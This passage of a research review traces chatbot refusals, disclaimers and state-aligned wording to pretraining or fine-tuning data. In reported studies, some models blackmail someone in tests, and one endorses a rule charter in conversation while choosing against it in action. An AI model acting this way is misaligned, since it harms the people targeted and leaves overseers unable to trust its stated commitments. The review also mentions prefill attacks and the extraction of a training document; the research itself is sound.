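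The shifts were also concentrated at the beginning of answers. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the chat model's chosen token was within the base model's top five. These findings support the common view that disclaimers and stock refusals come from fine-tuning, and they explain why an observer can learn the most from an answer's first few words.

But the method understates the effect of fine-tuning, because at every step the base model is continuing the chat model's text, not its own. Suppose a refusal is ten tokens long, and the base model gives the first token a probability of 1 per cent and each of the other nine 95 per cent, given the tokens before it. Nine of the ten positions count as unshifted. Yet the base model would write the whole refusal only about six times in a thousand (0.01 × 0.95⁹), because it would rarely produce the first token.

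Comparing ranks can also miss a change in frequency. If "I'm" is already the base model's most probable opening at 40 per cent and fine-tuning raises it to 95, the position counts as unshifted even though more than twice as many refusals now begin this way. The comparison could therefore show little sign of a habit that pretraining started and ratings amplified, as described earlier.

Lin and colleagues also showed that a prompt can supply the style without any fine-tuning. They put three fixed example answers and a set of general instructions before each question. With this prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed some fine-tuned chat models on their tests. The example answers ended with safety-related disclaimers. An untuned model can evidently write boilerplate if its prompt demonstrates it, and a user who doesn't see the prompt can't tell whether the boilerplate came from the prompt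 or from fine-tuning.

Researchers have since applied the method to models that work through mathematical problems. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that after training on example answers, 78.9 per cent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 per cent shifted, close to the 2023 figures. Many of the changes again concerned formatting and presentation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that training on example answers more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked results changed far fewer positions and mostly reordered the base model's leading candidates. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning kept models closer to their base versions than training on example answers did.

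If the same pattern holds for refusals, a phrase that the base model almost never writes probably came from example answers, while ratings would mainly strengthen phrases it already used. None of these three papers tested refusals, and rewarding correct sums differs from rewarding what human raters prefer. But Šekrst's measurements of a disclaimer fit the pattern. After the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the OLMo 2 base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.13 per cent. Training on examples raised that to 24.6 per cent, and later preference training left it almost unchanged at 23.1 per cent.

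Researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning changes much besides style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the debate and cites work in which performance kept improving as developers added more fine-tuning data, which suggests that fine-tuning changes more than phrasing. On either view, disclaimers and refusal words are among the changes.

### Chatbot text on the web

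Comparisons between base and chat models rest on the assumption that pretraining and fine-tuning use different kinds of text. That was nearly true when developers assembled the Pile, but it has become less true since people began posting chatbot answers online. Babuschkin attributed Grok's mention of OpenAI to such answers in its training data.

Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in Dolma, a newer collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and found 0.28 occurrences per billion tokens, or about 730 in all. The example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 2 contain the phrase about 2,660 times per billion tokens. They total only about 0.65 billion tokens, so they contain roughly 1,700 copies, more than twice as many as Dolma, which is about 4,000 times their size.

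The probability that OLMo 2 would continue the disclaimer with "feelings" stayed near zero across four trillion tokens of pretraining and rose only with fine-tuning. This was unexpected because the pretraining data included chatbot transcripts, which should have made the base model more likely to continue the disclaimer in the usual way as pretraining went on.

The base model had also learned from the web how to write about chatbots. Phrases such as "the chatbot replied" appeared in 29 per cent of its continuations. It wrote in the first person as an AI far less often, and 74 per cent of those cases occurred when the prompt was a story about a chatbot. The model could take on the role of an AI, but it needed a cue in the prompt. This supports the critics' suspicion that the label "Assistant" had produced some of the refusals in 2024.

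Her result weakens the idea that stray chatbot text alone can make a disclaimer habitual, at least in a small model and for this phrase. It is weaker evidence about the chat-like refusals of Qwen and Gemma, whose pretraining text is not public. Dolma was also a stand-in for OLMo 2's exact pretraining mixture, and a collection with more chatbot text might have had a different effect.

### Refusals that developers put into pretraining

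Developers can also put refusals into the pretraining text on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, built this way. The researchers used a classifier to score web pages for harmfulness, then had a language model turn the most harmful pages into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines. They instructed the model to write replies stating clearly that the request could not be fulfilled, explaining why and, where suitable, offering an alternative. To vary the conversations, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations.

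SafeLM's developers also rewrote milder harmful pages as educational text and added moral lessons in the style of web articles. When prompts invited a harmful continuation, an ordinary base model produced one 44 per cent of the time, and SafeLM's base version did so 11 per cent of the time. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that SafeLM refused more often, because a base model can also fail to comply by changing the subject or writing nonsense. Still, SafeLM had seen a great many explicit refusals before fine-tuning began.

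Maini and colleagues separately tested what each ingredient contributed. They gave each version ordinary safety fine-tuning, then trained it further on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to erode learned refusals. The list gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

- Ordinary web text: 38.8 per cent
- Only the safest web text: 43.8 per cent
- With rewritten harmful pages added: 33.6 per cent
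- With refusal conversations added as well: 25.1 per cent
- With moral lessons added as well: 20.0 per cent

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse, which counts against the suggestion that filtering explains Gemma's refusals. This evidence is indirect, because the figures are from models that had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, while Gemma's refusals came from a base model.

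After safety fine-tuning, SafeLM and the ordinary model both refused nearly every harmful request, so an observer could not have told from the refusals which model had learned to refuse in pretraining. When both were then trained on mathematics, the ordinary model's failure rate nearly quadrupled, while SafeLM's rose only a little. How well refusals survive unrelated training may therefore be better evidence of their origin than their phrasing is, but only someone who can retrain the model can run that test.

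Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, went further and inserted stock wording throughout the pretraining text. They divided each document into passages of up to about 100 words and labeled each passage at its end as "Safe", or as "Unsafe" with the type of harm. They added an end-of-text marker to the "Unsafe" labels so that the model would learn to stop. They later fine-tuned the model on answers containing the same labels.

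Verdicts like these would show every sign of deliberate fine-tuning described at the start. They hardly vary, they do not read like ordinary web text, and the "Unsafe" form appears only on certain subjects. The developer would have chosen them deliberately, but the model first learned them in pretraining. This case is unusual because few developers are likely to show users such labels.

Li and colleagues compared their model with SafeLM and with a model that had only ordinary safety fine-tuning. As with SafeLM, the stage at which a model learned to refuse made little difference when users asked directly, and all three models declined almost every such harmful request. The model trained with verdicts was the best at resisting attacks, such as when an attacker wrote the first words of a compliant answer and left the model to continue.

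### Training on descriptions of good behaviour

Some developers now train models on documents that describe how an AI should behave, as well as on examples of it behaving that way. The documents look like pretraining text, with no user and no reply. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent, and extra documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Later fine-tuning weakened both effects but did not remove them.

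Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on generated documents about Anthropic's statement of Claude's values and on stories about AIs that act admirably. In tests where the model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic calls the method "synthetic document fine-tuning", and other researchers call much the same thing "midtraining". It comes after pretraining but uses neither example answers nor ratings, so it does not fit well into the usual two-stage division of training.

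A model can learn a company's own wording this way and later reproduce it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss coaxed Claude Opus 4.5 into reproducing a long document about its values that was not part of its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic published the full text in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it "plays a crucial role" in the training process. Someone who saw sentences from the document in one of Claude's answers could have correctly attributed them to Anthropic, but could not have told whether Claude had learned them from the document or from example answers.

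Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise such a document without acting on it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a base model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

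In a second version, 164 of those examples, or 2 per cent, favoured profit over the charter, and the model's rate of following the charter fell to 13 per cent. Yet in conversation both versions discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly the same rate, so someone who judged the second version by its answers would have thought it followed the charter.

Baines and colleagues saw the same split within single answers when they replaced the example decisions with reinforcement learning. A version of Google's Gemma 4 that reasons before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word, using phrases that appeared only in the documents, and then picked the more profitable ship. The quotations were reliable evidence of what the model had been trained on, but they did not predict which ship it would pick.

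## Official wording learned from pretraining text

A model can learn a government's stock sentences without any developer choosing them, because governments publish a great deal of text and usually let anyone copy it. The fullest evidence is in *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. In six studies, five of them about China, they searched training data for official text, tested whether commercial models had memorised it, trained a model on more of it, and compared models' answers in different languages. Most of the commercial models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, American companies with no obvious reason to teach a chatbot the Chinese government's line.

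### Official text in a public training set

Waight and colleagues needed text they could trace to the Chinese state. One source was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had identified as following scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles. The other source was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers call both kinds "state-coordinated media".

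OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their pretraining data, so the search covered CulturaX, a public collection built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use. Its Chinese portion contains about 189.5 million documents. The study's companion site explains the matching on a page titled *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* A program divided each document into words, and the words into overlapping sequences of five. It then compared each web document with the state articles by cosine similarity, a score that runs from 0, when two documents share no sequences, to 1, when their sequences are the same. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, the score is

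similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in one document × sequences in the other)

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. For a news article with 100 sequences and a web page with 400, the denominator is √(100 × 400), or 200, so a match requires 40 shared sequences. A single copied passage of 44 words contains that many.

Two research assistants checked this threshold by reading pairs of documents. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one thought 85.6 per cent showed copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other thought 94.8 per cent did. Both found copying more often at higher scores.

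About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese collection, matched the state's text. The rate was higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword, with the peak for plenary meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, matches to the state's text outnumbered matches to Wikipedia's by about 12 to one. The ratio to pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site itself was about 41 to one, but that comparison leaves out Wikipedia text copied to other sites.

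Official text had clearly spread well beyond official sites. Only 12.2 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or Chinese news site, compared with 7.64 per cent of all the Chinese documents, though the 12.2 per cent is probably too low because the researchers' list of sites was incomplete. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the party's Beijing committee, supplied only 4,059 of the 3.1 million. The top ten also included the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer.

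Most matched pages shared only some passages with an article and often contained unrelated material too. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than direct scraping of scripted articles does. A developer who removed every government site from its data would therefore leave much of this language in place.

These figures undercut one sign that observers use to detect fine-tuning, that an answer does not read like ordinary web text, because official prose is ordinary in Chinese web text about a party plenum. The count also misses much of the state's influence because it doesn't measure the critical writing that censors removed. The pages that did not match are therefore not an independent sample of Chinese opinion.

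### What commercial models can complete from memory

CulturaX shows what a developer would find on the web, but not what OpenAI or Anthropic used. To learn about commercial models, the researchers tested for memorisation, which is when a model can complete a passage from its training text almost word for word. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 most typical of the other text. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase, set the temperature to zero so it would produce its most probable continuation, and compared the result with the real ending.

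The comparison used edit distance, the number of characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing this by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.4 counted as memorised. An ending of 20 characters could therefore differ in seven places and still count as memorised.

Under this rule, five models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. One completed phrase was a series of fixed party slogans, from Xi Jinping's thought for "a New Era" through the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences" to the "Two Upholds". A stricter limit of 0.2 roughly halved the rates.

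The models completed the official phrases at least as often as the general ones. This was a demanding comparison because many of the general phrases were website boilerplate, such as statements that a site only stored information and took no responsibility for it, or that republishing an article did not imply agreement with it.

The researchers also tested whether official phrases are easier to complete because they have fewer possible endings. In a 5 per cent sample of Chinese CulturaX, they counted the different ways in which web pages continued each ten-word beginning and measured the entropy, which is lower when the endings are more predictable. The official phrases had a much higher median entropy than the general ones, at 0.836 against 0.002. About 44 per cent of the general beginnings had only one ending in the sample, compared with 6.5 per cent of the official ones.

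Waight and colleagues conclude that models memorise the official phrases because the state repeats them so often. Their sample fits this only partly, since the median official beginning appeared 89 times in it and the median general one 3,469 times. This may be because the makers of CulturaX had removed duplicate documents, which would delete many reprints of a news article but leave a copyright notice that appears on thousands of different pages. A company that removed fewer duplicates would have trained its model on more copies of each news article.

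The researchers also tried longer passages, choosing three consecutive sentences at random from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Given the first half of each passage, the five models produced 50 near-copies of the second half, covering 37 different passages. Each model produced at least one, and Claude 3 Opus produced 26.

Four of the models completed a report of the condolences Xi sent to Vladimir Putin after a passenger plane caught fire at a Moscow airport. Such messages follow a formula, so a model might complete this one after training only on similar messages. Claude 3 Opus reproduced the ending of a passage about the political education of legal officials exactly (an edit distance of zero), which a formula is less likely to explain.

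A completed phrase is good evidence that the model was trained on that phrase or close copies of it, but it does not show at which stage. The American models probably learned the phrases in pretraining, because web collections contain a lot of this text and an American company would have little reason to write Chinese party slogans into its example answers. Fine-tuning is a more plausible second source for a model from a Chinese company.

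A model's failure to complete a phrase is much weaker evidence about its training text than a successful completion. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce only about 1 per cent of its training text. They chose their 20-word phrases because models were especially likely to have memorised them, so the completion rates do not measure how much official text a model had trained on. The test also left out phrases that models refused to complete, an average of 63 official and 40 general phrases per model. The Claude models in particular often declined, citing copyright or sensitivity, so fine-tuning can hide a phrase that a model memorised earlier.

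After the journal accepted the paper, the researchers repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The companion site's page, *Memorization Evidence*, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Messing, a co-author who built the site, says the rates are far higher than before and are still at least as high for official phrases as for general ones.

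Part of that rise could come from changes in method. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The program also searched the whole output for the expected ending instead of only the start, so longer outputs gave it more chances to find a match. The newer models also had a system prompt that told them to continue the text without comment. These changes do not bias the comparison between official and general phrases within each model, since both kinds of phrase went through the same procedure.

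### Training a model on state news

Memorising a phrase does not mean that a model will adopt the position behind it, as the experiments on charters and trade routes showed. Waight and colleagues therefore changed what a model trained on and observed its answers. They used Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta whose original pretraining text contained very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining in three separate versions:

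- One version trained on scripted news.
- Another trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, which the researchers matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- The last trained on general Chinese web pages, after the researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated text.

All three versions then went through the same fine-tuning on 6,706 ordinary instructions and answers, mostly in English. The comparison model was a fourth copy of Llama 2 that received this fine-tuning but no extra Chinese text. The researchers asked every version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o then judged whether the altered version's answer or the comparison model's was more favourable to China. If the extra text made no difference, each would be judged more favourable about half the time.

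After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the altered model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. No example was longer than 512 tokens, so the training text totalled at most 3.3 million tokens. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Chinese web text evidently has some of this slant even without the scripts, and the scripts add to it.

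The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how much a model's reply could change. The altered versions had trained on 64,000 examples when they answered.

| Extra pretraining text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. Power is concentrated in the central government. |
| General web pages | Yes. It is a unitary state led by the Communist Party. |
| Unscripted state news | No. It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. |
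| Scripted news | No. It is a democracy, and its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". |

The model trained on scripted news gave the official line in official wording, although nobody had fine-tuned it to defend the Chinese government. Fine-tuning can't explain the differences between the four answers because all four copies received the same examples. A reader who saw only the last answer would probably suspect that the developer had trained the model to give it.

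Individual answers did not always fit the pattern. Asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on general web pages said yes and described the electoral system as multi-party. The version trained on unscripted state news also called them fair, but then listed unfair rules. The evidence for a pattern is how favourable the answers were across the full set of questions. The researchers did not count how many answers used official phrases.

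The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The state news was the last text Llama 2 was trained on before fine-tuning, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for the political science site Good Authority, urges caution for this reason. The change might be smaller if a company mixed the same articles into trillions of other tokens. But the researchers found a similar result when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a later and smaller model.

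Translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese reduced the effect of the state news, even though the examples were ordinary instructions and their content stayed the same. So fine-tuning can weaken a slant from pretraining without addressing the topic, and a model's official-line answers in a given language may depend partly on how little fine-tuning its developer did in that language.

### Comparing answers across languages

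The extra training on state news affected answers to Chinese questions most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese, and it shifted English answers somewhat. This suggested a test for commercial models, whose training text outsiders cannot change. If a model learned a favourable view of the Chinese government from Chinese text, it should express that view more strongly when asked a question in Chinese than when asked the same question in English.

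In the version of this test with human judges, the researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which question had produced which answer, then chose the answer in each pair that was more positive about its subject. On average, 75.3 per cent of them chose the answer to the Chinese-language question. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, which was no different from guessing.

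The researchers then had language models judge answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the question in Chinese won 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, the larger model. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites showed the same tendency. Pan and Xu also compare languages in their survey of deployed models.

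The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. Local media in such a country probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. The less free a country's press was, the more often the models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

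Newer models show the same pattern. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in a later run covering 38 countries, where −1 would mean that the two moved in exactly opposite directions. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone cannot identify the cause. The researchers ruled out the possibility that some languages produce more positive answers about everything, because the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages. The results also changed little when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

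If a model favours a government more in that country's language than in others, this suggests that the bias came from pretraining, because official text is concentrated in that language. An American company that wanted its model to defend the Chinese government would have no reason to do so only in Chinese, and even less reason to make it favour Turkmenistan's rulers in Turkmen. Training on whatever text exists in each language explains both cases.

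Fine-tuning could still widen the gap between languages, even if nobody intended the model to repeat the official line. If a company does most of its fine-tuning in English, it may teach the model to give critical or balanced answers in English and leave the other languages closer to their pretraining text. The experiment with translated instructions supports this. Chinese-speaking raters might also reward different answers than English-speaking raters do.

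The absence of a difference between languages is harder to interpret because, as Waight and colleagues point out, a company could remove the difference by translating questions behind the scenes or by fine-tuning extensively, while the influence of official text remained. DeepSeek's models illustrate the problem. Across both languages combined, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did on 99 per cent of questions. Messing found that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was the most favourable to China of nine recent models in both English and Chinese, and his spot checks found the party phrase "whole-process people's democracy" in its English answers.

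Deliberate fine-tuning is a better explanation than Chinese web text alone for an official line that is as strong in English as in Chinese, and DeepSeek's official answers have also changed between releases. But a model with a larger share of Chinese text in its pretraining might also use official phrasing in English, as Llama 2 did to a lesser degree. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta publishes enough about its data for an outsider to compare the two explanations directly.

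### When official wording is common in the corpus

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive. The corpus study examines a public collection, the memorisation test does not measure opinions, the training experiment only imitates commercial practice, and the language comparisons are indirect. They argue that state influence on training data best explains the results of all six together. This conclusion is reasonable for the American models, because there is little support for the main rival explanation, that developers deliberately taught them the Chinese government's line.

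Their findings also explain how a minority of the training text can produce uniform answers. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it publishes a great deal, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. Consistent phrasing matters because a model can produce the most common wording more often than it appears in the training text. Suppose that 24 per cent of the text on a topic uses one official formula, and 76 other phrasings account for 1 per cent each. If each phrasing is treated as a single choice, software that always picks the most probable option will produce only the official formula. If the software instead samples at a temperature of 0.6, the formula's share rises from 24 to about 72 per cent.

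A model can repeat the official line almost every time even when most of its training text put the matter differently. Near-identical answers are therefore poor evidence that anyone rewarded the official wording. An official tone that appears only on certain topics is also poor evidence of this, because state-coordinated text is itself concentrated on leaders and party institutions.

An official party phrase that is common in the pretraining text may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Before drawing conclusions from such a phrase, an observer needs to know how common it is in text on the same subject and in the same language.

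If a model completes an official sentence in the memorisation test, that is good evidence that its training data included official text. But American models also complete such sentences, so a completion by a Chinese model does not show that its developer taught it the government's position. Outside knowledge about the developer is stronger evidence of that. For example, China reportedly requires developers to prepare thousands of questions for their models to decline.

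Official wording is better evidence of authorship. Few people outside the party and the state press write "whole-process people's democracy" unprompted, so a model that uses the phrase probably learned it from their text, either directly or through copies, perhaps on a biotechnology company's website. The same reasoning applies to institutions with no political aims. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models similarly. A chatbot that repeats a health ministry's advice may have learned it from the ministry's own pages and their many copies.

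Pretraining on state media explains official prose better than it explains refusals. News articles present a position at length, and a model trained on them can learn to do the same, but they contain far fewer examples of declining to discuss the subject. If a model answers one question about Taiwan with a paragraph of official prose and another with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", state media could account for the paragraph, but the refusal probably has another source.

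## Tracing refusals to published training data

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can check whether a stock phrase was in it and at which stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, has published the training data for OLMo 2, the model in Šekrst's study of disclaimers. It has also published the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, a family of chat models it built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining text, so a search can show that a phrase was in Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples but not whether Llama had already learned it.

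### Searching both stages for a phrase

An exact search counts word-for-word copies of a phrase, and a near search looks for reworded ones. The searcher then has to divide each count by the size of the collection, because pretraining text is thousands of times larger than fine-tuning data. Reading some of the matching documents also helps. If "I can't help with that" appears mostly in novels and customer-service forums, those copies are a poor explanation for a refusal to discuss weapons.

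*OLMoTrace*, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), describes Ai2's tool for exact searches of everything that the 32-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2 trained on. This includes data from mid-training, a smaller stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Fine-tuning | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

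The tool keeps an index of the training text in alphabetical order, so it can find a passage in a few steps. For each answer from the model, it finds the longest runs of words that also occur in the training data. It then keeps the most unusual runs, up to 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer, and shows as many as ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

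The tool scores how unusual a run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, so long runs of rare words rank highest. This favors a borrowed line of fiction over a disclaimer, which is short and consists mostly of common words. In an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's tests, the tool keeps 23 runs, and a disclaimer might not be among them. A very short refusal contains fewer competing runs, and the tool will show the whole sentence if it occurs in the data.

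Šekrst's counts can be used to compare how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appeared in pretraining and fine-tuning. At the rate she found in Dolma, her stand-in for the pretraining text, 4,575 billion tokens would contain about 1,280 copies, compared with roughly 1,700 in the fine-tuning examples. The totals are similar, but the phrase would appear about once every 3.6 billion tokens in pretraining and once every 376,000 tokens in fine-tuning, making it about 9,500 times as frequent in fine-tuning.

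The difference in frequency fits her finding that the model learned the phrase's usual continuation only in fine-tuning. A random sample of ten documents from all these copies would not show this difference, since about four would come from pretraining and six from fine-tuning.

Her counts don't show what kind of request the phrase answered. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides some of this information for a related collection, the general fine-tuning examples for Tülu 2. Before using the examples in their own experiments, the researchers ran a keyword filter to delete refusals containing set phrases, including "I apologize, but" and a disclaimer starting with "As an AI language model". They worried that a model trained on these refusals would learn to contradict itself when refusing. The fine-tuning data evidently contained these phrases in answers that declined something.

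Near matches are harder to find. Ai2's researchers compared several methods for checking Tülu 3's training data for leaked test questions, and *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that searching for shared eight-token sequences worked best. Comparing texts by meaning could in principle catch a paraphrase, but the researchers found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different text on the same subject.

Eight tokens is long for a refusal. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has eight words, so if each word counts as a token, replacing "help" with "assist" leaves no eight-token match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with the names changed and found a similar weakness. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a measure of how highly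 the true source ranked, because each new name broke the match. Refusals that mention the request, such as "I can't help you forge a passport", would probably cause the same problem. Finding no exact match is therefore weak evidence that similar phrases were absent from the training data.

Counts from older collections also go out of date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Chatbot phrases are probably much more common in pretraining data drawn from the current web than in OLMo 2's.

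### Refusals in public fine-tuning sets

The largest study of published refusals is *Cannot or Should Not?*, by von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024). They collected 8,650 refusals from public fine-tuning and chat datasets. To find them, they started with known examples, searched for texts with a similar meaning, and had a language model check the results. This method is likely to favour refusals that resemble the first examples.

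More than half of the collection, 4,894 refusals, came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Another 884 came from ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. Earlier chatbots therefore wrote much of the refusal wording in these public sets, so a developer who trains on them also trains on other companies' phrases. Finding a phrase in a fine-tuning set shows where a model could have learned it, but not who first wrote it.

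Von Recum and colleagues sorted the refusals by reason into 16 categories. Some were about things a model should not do, such as breaking the law or invading someone's privacy. Others were about things it cannot do, such as producing an image or answering without enough information. LLaMA 1 often produced this second kind of refusal before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning sets contain such refusals too, so a model may have learned them during either pretraining or fine-tuning.

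Many of the refusals gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request. Four people each labelled the same 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27 per cent of them. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples for this test, which probably lowered agreement. The full collection contained clusters of very similar refusals, and that kind of repetition teaches a model a template.

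Tülu 3's published data show how one developer assembled its refusals. Three safety sets supplied 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts for training on example answers, or about 12 per cent:

- CoCoNot, with 10,983 prompts, covers requests that a model should not simply comply with, including incomplete questions and questions that treat it as a person.
- WildJailbreak, with 50,000, includes attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers.
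- WildGuardMix, also with 50,000, mixes harmful and harmless requests.

Refusals may make up far less than 12 per cent of the example answers. CoCoNot includes contrasting requests that the model should answer, and *WildGuard* (2024) describes the source of the third set as containing both refusals and compliant answers.

Ai2 decided that Tülu 3 should decline certain requests, but OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied much of the wording. Ai2 used GPT-4o to replace many answers from weaker models, including those in WildGuardMix. Ai2 also deleted answers containing information about models or their developers and filtered out keywords such as "OpenAI". That filter would have caught the sentence that embarrassed xAI by mentioning OpenAI's policy. Ai2's staff wrote answers by hand for only 24 prompts and used each prompt ten times.

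### Finding refused topics without the data

Researchers can also use published safety data to test methods meant for models whose data are secret. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search that gets a model to name topics it avoids and uses each one to find more. To check a topic, the program sends the model six requests about it and counts the topic as refused if at least three fail.

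They tried the search on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, whose safety data cover 36 topics. According to the paper's summary, the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the detailed results add up to 30, or 83 per cent, which matches the rate in the main text. Asking the model what it refuses found 28 with fewer prompts.

Both methods found every topic in the harm categories. Four of the six topics the search missed involved treating the model as a person, such as asking it to express curiosity. The search may have missed a topic because the model never learned to refuse it. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so a topic's presence in both lists doesn't prove that the safety data caused the refusal.

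Rager and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason before answering. It refused questions about Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and other subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Llama-3.3-70B answered questions on the same subjects. Since DeepSeek built its model from Llama, this difference is good evidence that DeepSeek's fine-tuning introduced the refusals. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek wanted them in this model or whether they came from the example answers that its larger R1 model supplied for the fine-tuning.

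DeepSeek-R1-70B often skipped its reasoning before refusing. Rager and colleagues call this "thought suppression" and interpret it as a sign that the model had memorised answers in line with the party's positions. This is plausible, because a model can give a memorised answer without reasoning.

Skipped reasoning is a weak sign of a refusal, however. In a test on 300 answers, half of them refusals, the model skipped its reasoning in 96 per cent of the refusals, but only 60 per cent of the answers without reasoning were refusals. Those rates imply that it skipped its reasoning in about 144 of the 150 refusals and 96 of the 150 other answers, which makes skipping only 1.5 times as common among refusals. Some of the non-refusals without reasoning were long statements of the official line, which fits the idea of memorisation, but many were short replies to harmless questions. Visible reasoning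 was a better sign that an answer was not a refusal, since only about 6 of the 60 answers that had it were refusals.

Skipping the reasoning also caused few refusals. When the researchers forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three, including one about types of tea. They also compared the scores the model gave to "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer. The gap was about 3.4 times as large without reasoning, which they take as evidence of a push towards refusal. But the ratio alone doesn't show which word scored higher. If "Okay" did in both conditions, the larger gap would mean a stronger preference for answering.

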